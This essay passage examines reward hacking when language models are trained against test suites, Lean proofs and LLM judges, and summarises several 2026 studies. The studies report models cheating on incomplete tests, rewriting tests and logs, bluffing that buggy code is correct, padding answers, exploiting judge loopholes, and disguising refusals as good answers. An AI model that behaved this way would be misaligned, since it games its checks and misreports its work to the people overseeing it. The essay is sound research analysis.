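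Checking only the final answer against a key is weaker because it doesn't measure the reasoning. This matters more when the answer is easy to guess. A policy that guesses at random among 999 candidates is right about once in a thousand tries, but on a four-option question it passes a quarter of the time. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that rewarding only final answers encourages models to guess and to fabricate reasoning, since a careful derivation and an invented one earn the same reward if both reach the right answer.

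Test suites check a program on only some inputs. Suppose a developer asks for a program that solves the counting problem for any limit, and the policy submits the rounding shortcut. A tester might try limits of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The shortcut passes all four, because every power of ten leaves the same remainder when divided by 15, and the error depends only on that remainder. The shortcut is wrong for 4 of every 15 limits, so ten limits picked at random would catch it about 95% of the time. The number of tests therefore matters less than whether they can fail for different reasons.

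Code quality is the hardest of these to check. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or too tangled to change safely. Automatic tools can measure some of this, such as running time or known security flaws. Whether the design will suit future requirements is a matter of judgment, so a developer who wants to reward good design needs a reviewer or an LLM judge.

The order is only approximate. A thorough test suite may be a better check than matching answers to true-or-false questions, which a policy can guess correctly half the time. Developers often combine checks, so a coding reward may include tests, a speed limit and a judge's score for readability, each with its own gaps.

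### Mathematics with and without certificates

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model produced the mathematical arguments, while the company helped to formalize the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. This second release was less thoroughly checked. About 42% of its main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

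OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also corrected 14 more. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 affected manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure counts only problems found early. A sound estimate of the error rate would require closely reading a random sample. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs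 to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have not been verified in Lean.

Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign, provided that the Lean code followed the written argument, which it doesn't always do. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the code does not faithfully translate the written proof. In particular, it often places stronger conditions on derivatives than the corresponding written results do. The Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

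According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, though not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The checker worked correctly on the code it received. The mismatch arose in the translation between that code and the text, which people have to inspect themselves.

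A certificate also doesn't measure whether a mathematician can learn anything from a proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop, Infobae reports, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other authors better. Rewarding a policy only for proofs that Lean accepts would protect correctness well but would not encourage readable exposition, which is closer to judgment.

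The manuscripts are evidence about checking finished work, not about how training against Lean affects a model. A sign error is an ordinary mistake that can be explained without a Goodhart effect.

### Cheating in code

The main objection to the claim that judgment is more exposed is that so much of the documented reward hacking comes from code, where verifiers are supposed to protect the skill. The numbers behind this objection are large.

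Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open models, chiefly one with 14 billion parameters, on programming contest problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite, which they had deliberately built with several known weaknesses. They also scored the same programs on a complete suite that did not affect the reward. The pass rate on the incomplete suite rose to 86%, while the rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, close to 65% of the programs were cheating, meaning that they passed the training tests but failed nearly all the tests in the complete suite.

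In one sequence on the same task, the model first wrote an honest solution. At step 40 it exploited the tests and described this as a legitimate approach. By step 140 it wrote in its reasoning that the program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests anyway. Beigi and colleagues found more generally that models became better at predicting what the tests would accept before they began to cheat often.

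A developer can patch a test suite and confirm that the patch works while the policy keeps what it has learned about exploiting tests. When the researchers blocked some weaknesses, models exploited the ones that remained. When they rewarded performance on the complete suite instead, visible cheating fell, but it returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward.

Because the researchers built in the weaknesses deliberately, their figures show how bad cheating can get, not how common it is in practice. Evidence from an ordinary benchmark suggests that weak tests also occur outside the laboratory. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects, each with tests that decide whether a proposed fix works. A 2026 audit by Rajan, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), found that 28.5% of the tasks accept at least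 one incorrect fix. This figure differs from the false positive rate in the last section, because a task counts toward the 28.5% even if its tests reject 99 wrong fixes for every one they accept. In training, though, one accepted wrong fix may be enough for a model to exploit if the model can find it.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Because these tasks have no honest solution, every pass is a cheat, and nobody has to judge the program. But the figure doesn't measure how often the model cheats when it could solve a task honestly.

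Code may be more exposed than advice to one form of cheating, in which a model tampers with the environment where people evaluate it. Wang and colleagues describe models that do this, for instance by rewriting tests or interfering with logs. A coding agent often needs permission to edit files and run programs, and those permissions may extend to the files that determine its reward. A model that only writes a reply to the woman can't edit her rating, though its reply can influence it.

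### How a verifier's errors spread

Whether a flaw in the verifier does lasting damage depends on what the policy learns from it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyzes this for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 60% of the policy's answers and a fifth of those are wrong. Then 48% of the policy's answers are right. If later in training it accepts 80% but half of those are wrong, only 40% are right, so correctness has fallen by 8 percentage points even though the reward has risen by 20.

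Two factors determine whether wrong answers become a larger share of the answers the verifier accepts. The first is their own effect on training. The more of them the policy produces, the more they shape the next update, so cheating can reinforce itself. The second is spillover from learning the task properly. A policy that learns to write short, tidy arithmetic may pass the counting problem more often, but it may also come to favor the rounding shortcut over the sound method, because the shortcut is shorter and tidier. Learning to list the multiples carefully would instead make the shortcut less likely, and if this effect is strong enough, the share of wrong answers shrinks despite the flawed verifier.

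The analysis treats training as smooth and the verifier as fixed, so it identifies possible mechanisms but doesn't predict how a particular run will turn out. In one language model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, verifier reward rose while correctness fell.

Arunkumar and colleagues observed this in a setting with almost no uncertainty about the truth. They used authorization policies, which are rules that decide whether to allow an AI agent's request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, which gives 124,416 possible combinations. The model had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. With so few combinations, a program can calculate exactly which features are enough to determine the decision, and so how accurate the explanation is. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the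 share of features that matter that are cited), minus small penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this exact score and on several degraded versions of it. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

| Reward used in training | Final score under that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
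| Is the decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Are the cited features enough to fix the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Do the features that matter appear (recall only)? | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The last two rewards don't penalize citing extra features, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one, it cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. If those three are all that matter, recall is perfect but precision is only 3/8, and the standard formula for combining the two gives 0.55 instead of 1. The padded list still earned full marks for being enough to determine the decision.

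Rewarding only the decision failed in a different way. The model was soon right every time, so all the solutions in a group received the same reward, their advantages were zero, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Its explanations didn't clearly get worse, but they didn't improve as they did with the exact score. A check that barely measures quality can therefore do little active harm, because once the model always passes it, the reward no longer changes the model.

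Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each verifier before training by showing it pairs of explanations of known quality. The decision-only check preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The check for sufficient features did so only 20.8% of the time but caused the sharper fall. The error rate alone therefore doesn't predict the damage, which also depends on whether the verifier errs by giving too much reward, whether the policy can easily produce what those errors reward, and whether the reward stays varied enough for training to continue. On this task, random errors weakened learning, and using an LLM as judge did no harm. But that judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, not decide whether advice was good.

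In all ten repeat runs with the sufficiency reward, the true score ended below that of the matching exact-reward run, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. The authors tried to explain why the size of the loss varied, but failed. Their description of verifiers in mathematics and code as exact fits poorly with the SWE-bench audit they cite. A test suite is exact only about the behavior it tests, and their own experiments show how much can go wrong in the behavior it doesn't test.

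### When a correctness reward teaches bluffing

A program is either correct or buggy, but tests can't always show which, because a failing input proves that there is a bug while passing every test doesn't prove that there are none. Bottman and Oblomkov asked what a model learns when it must review programs under this limitation.

The model answers either "buggy", with an input on which the program fails, or "correct", with no evidence. A checker can confirm the failing input, and then the model receives a reward of $r$. The answer "correct" always earns $b$, because the checker has no way to refute it. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is what they call a bluff. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$ when it tries, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average and the bluff earns $b$ for certain. To a first approximation, training favors honesty when

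$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of their code models started with $p = 0.735$. If both rewards are worth 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and the bluff earns 1, so training favors the bluff. Honest attempts earn more on average only if the reward for a valid failing input exceeds about 1.36 points. They tested the rule on small models in these program reviews, in logic puzzles, and in grade-school mathematics with a reward for answering "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in widespread bluffing.

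The success rate $p$ can change during training, which explains why some runs below the threshold recover. If the model gets better at finding failing inputs quickly enough, honest attempts become worthwhile before bluffs replace them. To isolate the effect of this improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. The lottery gave the same expected reward at the start but no reward for improving. On easier logic puzzles just below the threshold, at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. A checker that can confirm even one of the two answers therefore gives honesty a chance to recover.

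The reward for finding bugs has to be high enough to discourage bluffing but low enough to avoid false alarms. On correct programs, the answer "correct" always earns its reward, and models carry the habit over to buggy programs. As a result, runs with the bug reward just above the threshold drifted toward bluffing at first, almost completely in code, before they recovered. At three times the threshold, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, and reported bugs in the rest.

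The result is relevant to judgment because it shows that training can fail to reward the true answer even when one exists. Every program in the experiment was either correct or buggy, yet training could still teach the model to claim correctness without grounds, because that answer earned its reward without a check. Advice contains many such answers. For example, the woman may immediately accept the prediction "Your brother will probably help more than he says", and training based on her approval would then reward it without checking whether it was true.

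Bottman and Oblomkov also found that a model can bluff without having lost the relevant information. In the easier logic puzzles, they fitted a simple detector to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. They could still use it to read the true answer after honesty collapsed, so the training had changed what the model reported more than what it could work out.

### Whether known cases can rank the two domains

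Researchers found all these failures because they had a second check. Beigi and colleagues had a complete test suite, Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate the true score, Bottman and Oblomkov had introduced the bugs themselves, and Hansen's team compared Lean code with a paper. Someone who thinks judgment is more exposed can argue that code has many known cases because it is easy to recheck, and that advice may have more cases that nobody has found.

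*Verifier Errors in RLVR* supports part of this reply with a proof that compares two situations with the same verifier. In one, every answer the verifier accepts is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same records. No program that works from those records alone can tell the situations apart, and collecting more rewards from the same verifier doesn't help.

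The proof treats any accepted answer as possibly right or wrong. In practice, a person who reads the rounding shortcut can see that it is unsound, because they know arithmetic that isn't in the verifier's records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls a reliable check like this an audit, and proposes auditing some accepted answers to correct the direction of training. In the language-model experiment, this reversed the decline in correctness. The remedy depends on accurate audits, which are much easier to get for arithmetic than for the woman's decision.

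Counts of known failures can mislead. Suppose 1,000 accepted programs include 100 bad ones, and a second check finds 90 of them, while 1,000 approved pieces of advice include 300 bad ones, and reviewers find only 30. Code then has three times as many known failures as advice, but a third as many actual ones. We couldn't tell from the count alone that reviewers had missed 270 bad pieces of advice, because they would also have found 30 if there were only 30 and they caught them all.

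The reply refutes the argument that code must be more exposed because it has more known cases, but it does not prove that advice has more unknown ones. If failures found in code always counted as proof of good detection, and a lack of known failures in advice always counted as proof of hidden damage, no evidence could count against the claim that advice is more exposed. The reply also does not show that cheating in code is rare or that people catch most of it. SWE-bench Verified was a widely used benchmark, and it took a special audit to find how many of its tasks accept a wrong fix.

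A fair comparison would need to estimate how many failures the second check misses in each domain. For code, researchers can estimate this by running the check on programs known to be broken. For advice, they could insert a false pension rule into a reply to the woman and record whether reviewers notice. But this would measure only how well reviewers catch factual errors, not how well they catch advice that gives too much weight to her savings and too little to her father's wishes.

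## Judgment without an answer to check against

When people say that judgment has no ground truth, they may mean any of three things. There may be no correct answer. There may be a correct answer that nobody knows. Or someone may know the answer or be able to look it up, but checking every output against it would be impractical. A developer lacks a verifier in all three cases, but they call for different remedies and expose a model to Goodhart effects in different ways.

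### Two questions with missing answers

The woman's question about leaving her job to care for her father contains all three. There may be no fact about how many years of pension his comfort is worth. Nobody knows yet how fast his Parkinson's disease will progress. A pensions adviser could use the scheme's rules to work out in an hour how resigning would affect her pension, but if training produced 100,000 replies, checking that one point in all of them would take the adviser more than fifty years.

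Suppose a man on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Pharmacists know that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, so any of them could reject a reply that calls it safe. Nobody knows whether this man would bleed, and it is partly up to him how much risk to accept for pain relief. Still, most of what separates a good reply to him from a bad one is known, though checking it takes a lot of work. The quality of a reply to the woman depends much more on predicting events and weighing one value against another.

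Philosophers disagree about whether such weighing has a right answer. But if no reply were better than any other, judgment would not be exposed to Goodhart effects, because a reward that favored one reply could not make replies worse.

The woman's question does have better and worse replies, even if neither resigning nor staying is the right choice. A reply that misstates the pension rules or ignores her father's wishes is worse than one that avoids both mistakes. The target is therefore a range of defensible replies, much as Piran's proposal allows several admissible answers to one scenario, and training can push replies out of that range. It can also teach the model to present the defensible choice that raters prefer as the only defensible one. Judgment is exposed to Goodhart effects when better and worse replies exist but the available check can't reliably distinguish them. Researchers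 can create this situation deliberately by hiding a task's known answers from the judge.

### Arithmetic with the answer key withheld

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) keeps the skill the same and changes only the checker, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. This separates the effect of a missing answer from all the other differences between arithmetic and advice.

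The policies were two small models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that initially solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. The judges were eight ready-made language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wang gave each judge the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward increased with the judge's probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Wang trained 12 pairings of policy and judge, each two to four times with different random seeds. The table shows selected results at step 150, along with two control pairings in which the reward came from the answer key.

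| Source of reward | Policy | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 judge, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
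| Answer key | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points during training in any of the 12 pairings. Accuracy fell under the weaker judges, sometimes almost to zero.

The answer-key controls show how much of this to blame on the judges. In a larger test with 500 problems, training with the answer key improved the 1.5B policy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The policy could therefore learn from this training, so its failure to improve under the judges can be blamed on them. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022 from the key, too little to distinguish from zero, so its lack of progress under a judge isn't evidence against the judge. However, the 1B judge can be blamed for reducing that policy to 2%, because training with the answer key left it roughly where it started.

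A developer without the answer key could easily have missed all this. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training also rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, though Wang needed the key to compute it. Wang examined four of those pairings and found that most of the rise came from the policy giving its most common answer more consistently. The most common answers were not detectably better.

The accepted mistakes look like ones students make. In one problem about three children's drawings, the solution correctly finds that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the automatic marking counted as wrong, the most common first error was a bad plan for solving the problem (127 answers), followed by slips in calculation (54) and misread quantities (28). The judges gave a one-word verdict without working through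 the problem, so they often accepted fluent but wrong solutions. Wang found no special trick that disabled the judges.

Wang also asked what determines how far a policy can fool a judge. It could be the gap in ability between the two, which would mean that raters have to keep improving as models do. It could instead be the judge's own accuracy, in which case a good enough rater might stay good enough. Wang measured accuracy as the probability, before training, that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Wang measured the damage as the increase in the judge's error divided by the largest increase possible. For example, the 3B judge accepted 26.5% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and about 86% later, a rise of about 60 points out of a possible 73.5, or roughly 80%.

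Judges that were more accurate at the start suffered less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the ability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. In two comparisons Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the gap account. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment hardly covers raters who are less able than the model they rate.

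Wang also used only one task, one training recipe and judges that did no reasoning, and a current frontier model would rarely miss that 5, 8 and 28 make 41, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial training. The comparison within the experiment is more informative. The same policy on the same problems learned from the answer key and got worse under a weak judge that lacked it. This supports the view that a missing answer creates exposure to Goodhart effects. It also means that mathematics is protected only when the answers are checked. A strong judge can restore some of that protection on arithmetic by solving the problem itself, but no judge can work out from the woman's message how her father's illness will go.

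### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge that has the answer key can also fail. Some LLM judges that compare a reply with the correct answer will accept one that contains only a curly bracket or only the words "Thought process:". *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines whether a developer who knows about such flaws can predict which one a policy will exploit.

Their prediction multiplies how often the policy produces a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per training step. If 4% of them contain a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, that pattern produces about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of answers produces fewer than one. The policy should therefore pick up the first pattern, even though the judge accepts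 the second at a higher rate.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges, in 36 main runs. A rule-based checker, which the policy never saw, determined which answers were correct. In 12 runs the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. Multiplying the judge's error rate on each pattern of answer by how often the policy produced that pattern correctly predicted which one it would exploit in all 12. The judge's error rate alone predicted it in 6 of the 12, and the policy's rate alone in 2. In six further runs with only two patterns available, the product was again correct every time. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Policies exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

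All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a successful cheat gains more when the others fail. The advantage for a successful cheat was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

These flaws were rare in ordinary sampling, where only 19 of 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 patterns under study, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Advice may well differ, because language models already write many reassuring sentences, so training wouldn't depend on a rare pattern appearing by chance. A developer could estimate how often such sentences appear in replies to the woman by counting them. Measuring how often a judge wrongly credits them again requires replies known to be bad, which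 pharmacists could supply for the warfarin question more easily than anyone could for hers.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges answered in one word, so an obvious improvement is to let the judge reason before answering. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tried this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general user requests, which have no answer key.

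Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their gold judge, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some of these gave a score straight away, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges and had the gold judge score the results.

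When the judges scored immediately, training followed the same pattern as the 2022 overoptimization curves. Most policies eventually earned the maximum reward from their training judge while their gold scores dropped. A larger judge delayed the drop, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores, which were the experiment's measure of success, rose slowly at first, then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the best-scoring policy had learned to avoid the task and surround its refusal with text that led the judge to accept the refusal as right. The researchers saw this consistently in the roughly 100 replies they inspected by hand. The gold judge still missed it after they rewrote its instructions to warn about it.

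Other evaluations missed it too. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark judged here by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies did worse there, so the trick may depend on the starting model.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of replies was a poor predictor of how the gold judge would score policies trained with it. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 87.8, but its policies' gold scores fell. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 85.9, but its policies' gold scores rose. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning reached 86.0, and its policies' gold scores also fell.

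Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. Their results also fit the less welcome explanation that the small training judge acquired the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating it, so outputs that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that the weakness extends beyond one judge, though OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge.

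The judges missed the damage, but readers easily saw it, because someone who asks for an essay notices when they don't get one. Advice that pleases people by slightly distorting the truth would be harder to catch by reading a hundred replies.

### Medical answers marked against a rubric

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An LLM verifier applied the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This can fail if the verifier credits a criterion that the reply doesn't meet. It can also fail when the verifier marks every criterion correctly, because the rubric may leave out something important.

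For the man on warfarin, one criterion might read "explains the bleeding risk and suggests a safer painkiller". A careless verifier may pass a reply that only explains the risk, which is a verifier failure. The rubric itself has a gap if no criterion covers false statements, because a reply could then invent a dosage and still earn full marks from a perfect verifier.

To measure verifier failure, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the verifier's newly credited criteria every 25 steps. They counted a credit as wrong if a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly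 the same rise under the weak verifier in medicine.

These figures are shares of new credits, so their rise exaggerates the growth in cheating. As a policy runs out of real improvements to make, mistakes make up a larger share of new credits even if the verifier makes them no more often. But other evidence points to real harm. Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved until about step 350 and stayed near that level.

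The verifiers wrongly gave credit in three ways, with similar frequency: they accepted part of a compound requirement as the whole, treated something the reply only implied as explicit, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions.

Even the strong verifier didn't solve the second problem. The panel of three models chose the trained medical policy over the original model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

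The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things a reply should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the points a good answer covers is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. After training, replies met 42.5% of the "contains" criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the others, down from 51.6%. Replies also became 2.8 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't reweight the rubrics and train again.

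Judging "without the rubric" still involved criteria. The instructions were to score five named qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. Those are sensible standards for medical advice, but they penalize what the training had encouraged. Different instructions might have produced a smaller gap.

HealthBench is a further complication, because the policy with the strong verifier improved on its rubrics. But those rubrics also give most of their weight to what a reply contains, so HealthBench may have the same gap. The facts behind most medical answers are known, so a physician could settle the matter by checking the claims in a sample of replies, though this would cost money.

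### The gold judge as a proxy

Liu's and Mahmoud's experiments rely mainly on gold judges, so they can show that training moved a policy away from what a stronger judge prefers, but not directly that it moved away from good judgment. That further conclusion assumes that the stronger judge still recognizes quality in the unusual outputs that training produces.

When the assumption fails, a gold judge's scores can improve while quality falls. Suppose 300 of a policy's 1,000 replies are bad, and the gold judge catches 200 of them. Further training against a similar judge removes errors that both judges can detect and adds more that neither can. Now 500 replies are bad, but the number the gold judge catches has fallen from 200 to 50. Something like this happened to Liu's best-scoring policy, and only reading its replies revealed the problem.

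A gold judge can also report a loss of quality where there is none. If it is biased toward short answers, it will give lower scores to a policy that has learned to write thorough ones. Because the judge can overstate a loss as well as understate it, we can't treat the reported loss as either a minimum or a maximum.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel more thoroughly than most, comparing it with medical and science experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a scale that weights passes and fails equally, with 100 as perfect agreement, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training verifier (gpt-oss-120b) scored 80, and the weak verifier scored about 75. These results support ranking the weak verifier below the strong one, but not treating the panel as the better judge whenever it disagrees with the strong verifier. Some of the 15% to 21% of credits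 counted as wrong may therefore have been right.

The experts had marked answers from older models, not from policies trained against a verifier. Pan and colleagues point out that a policy moves further and further from the texts its reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A gold judge has to extrapolate too. The strong verifier here was also Liu's gold judge, so we know that it can match the panel on ordinary answers and still give high marks to refusals from a policy that has learned to persuade it.

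Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge during training. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, training has stopped helping. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's scores did, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. But they validated the measure against the panel, and it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

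This weakens some findings more than others. Wang and Lyu used a number or a rule, rather than a gold judge, to determine which answers were correct. Their results establish that policies exploit judges, but only on arithmetic and other mathematics problems. Liu's most striking result is also secure, because readers can tell a refusal from an essay without a gold judge. The falling scores under judges that didn't reason are weaker evidence because they rest on the gold judge alone.

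In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a panel of three frontier models judged replies to 432 medical prompts, with and without a rubric. On 304 of the prompts, the majority preferred the trained policy's reply with the rubric and the original model's reply without it. If one of the two replies really was better, one of these two respectable ways of judging picked the wrong one each time. When two counts of multiples of 3 and 5 disagree, a three-line program can show which is wrong, but medicine has no check that simple.

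For questions like the one about warfarin, researchers could pay pharmacists and physicians to check the trained policies' replies, and each reply checked would reduce the uncertainty about the gold judge's scores. They could also pay experts to check answers about the pension rules in the woman's question. But no amount of money would give them an answer key for how much her father's comfort should count against her savings. If a gold judge's scores for such advice fell during training, the advice might have become worse, or it might only have moved away from the kind of answer that judge scores highly.

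## Feedback that comes late or never

A few years after asking for advice, the woman will know things that nobody could have told her at the time, such as how fast her father's illness progressed, whether her brother helped and how much she missed her salary. If she told the developer, her report would be better evidence about the advice than any judge's score. But developers rarely get such reports, and the ones they do get are hard to learn from.

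### Delayed, noisy, censored and absent feedback

Feedback is *delayed* when the result arrives long after the decision. Someone who resigns at 52 on a model's advice may not feel the full effect on her pension until she retires, and by then nobody will be using that model.

Feedback is *noisy* when the result depends on many things besides the advice. Her father might die of a stroke two months after she resigns, or live for another ten years and need her every day. The same advice, given on the same information, would look very different in the two cases.

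Feedback is *censored* when people see only the result of the option they chose. If a woman resigns from her job, nobody will learn how the following years would have gone had she stayed. She could be miserable and still be better off than if she had stayed, and further information about her life would not reveal this.

Feedback is *absent* when nobody observes or reports the result. A chatbot user may never return to say what happened. And if her father told her to keep her job, she may never find out whether he meant it.

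Waiting helps only with delay. Collecting more cases helps with noise, but even a million cases don't show what would have happened if each person had chosen differently. The counting problem has none of these difficulties because the verifier can immediately compare any answer the policy gives with 533.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a short blog post, explains that a kind environment has clear rules and quick, accurate feedback, while a wicked one has unclear rules and late or uncertain feedback. A kind environment can still be difficult, as with chess, which takes years to master. The post gives programming as an example of a kind environment because a compiler points out errors immediately. But programming is only partly kind, because the compiler catches syntax errors,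 while poor design may cause no trouble for years.

In the worst environments, feedback arrives promptly but is misleading. Hogarth's example is an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. Advice can go wrong in the same way. If a chatbot tells the woman that her brother won't help, she may not ask him, he may not offer, and the prediction will seem right.

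In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, and Klein had studied impressive ones, such as those of fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them. A nurse in a neonatal ward has both, because infections in infants have early signs and she sees many infants. A stock trader has plenty of practice but probably no valid cues, because the price of a stock already reflects any that are public.

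Long-range political forecasting has the same problem. Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for many years and reported in 2005 that highly educated, experienced specialists predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment more than the experts, because they think long-term historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

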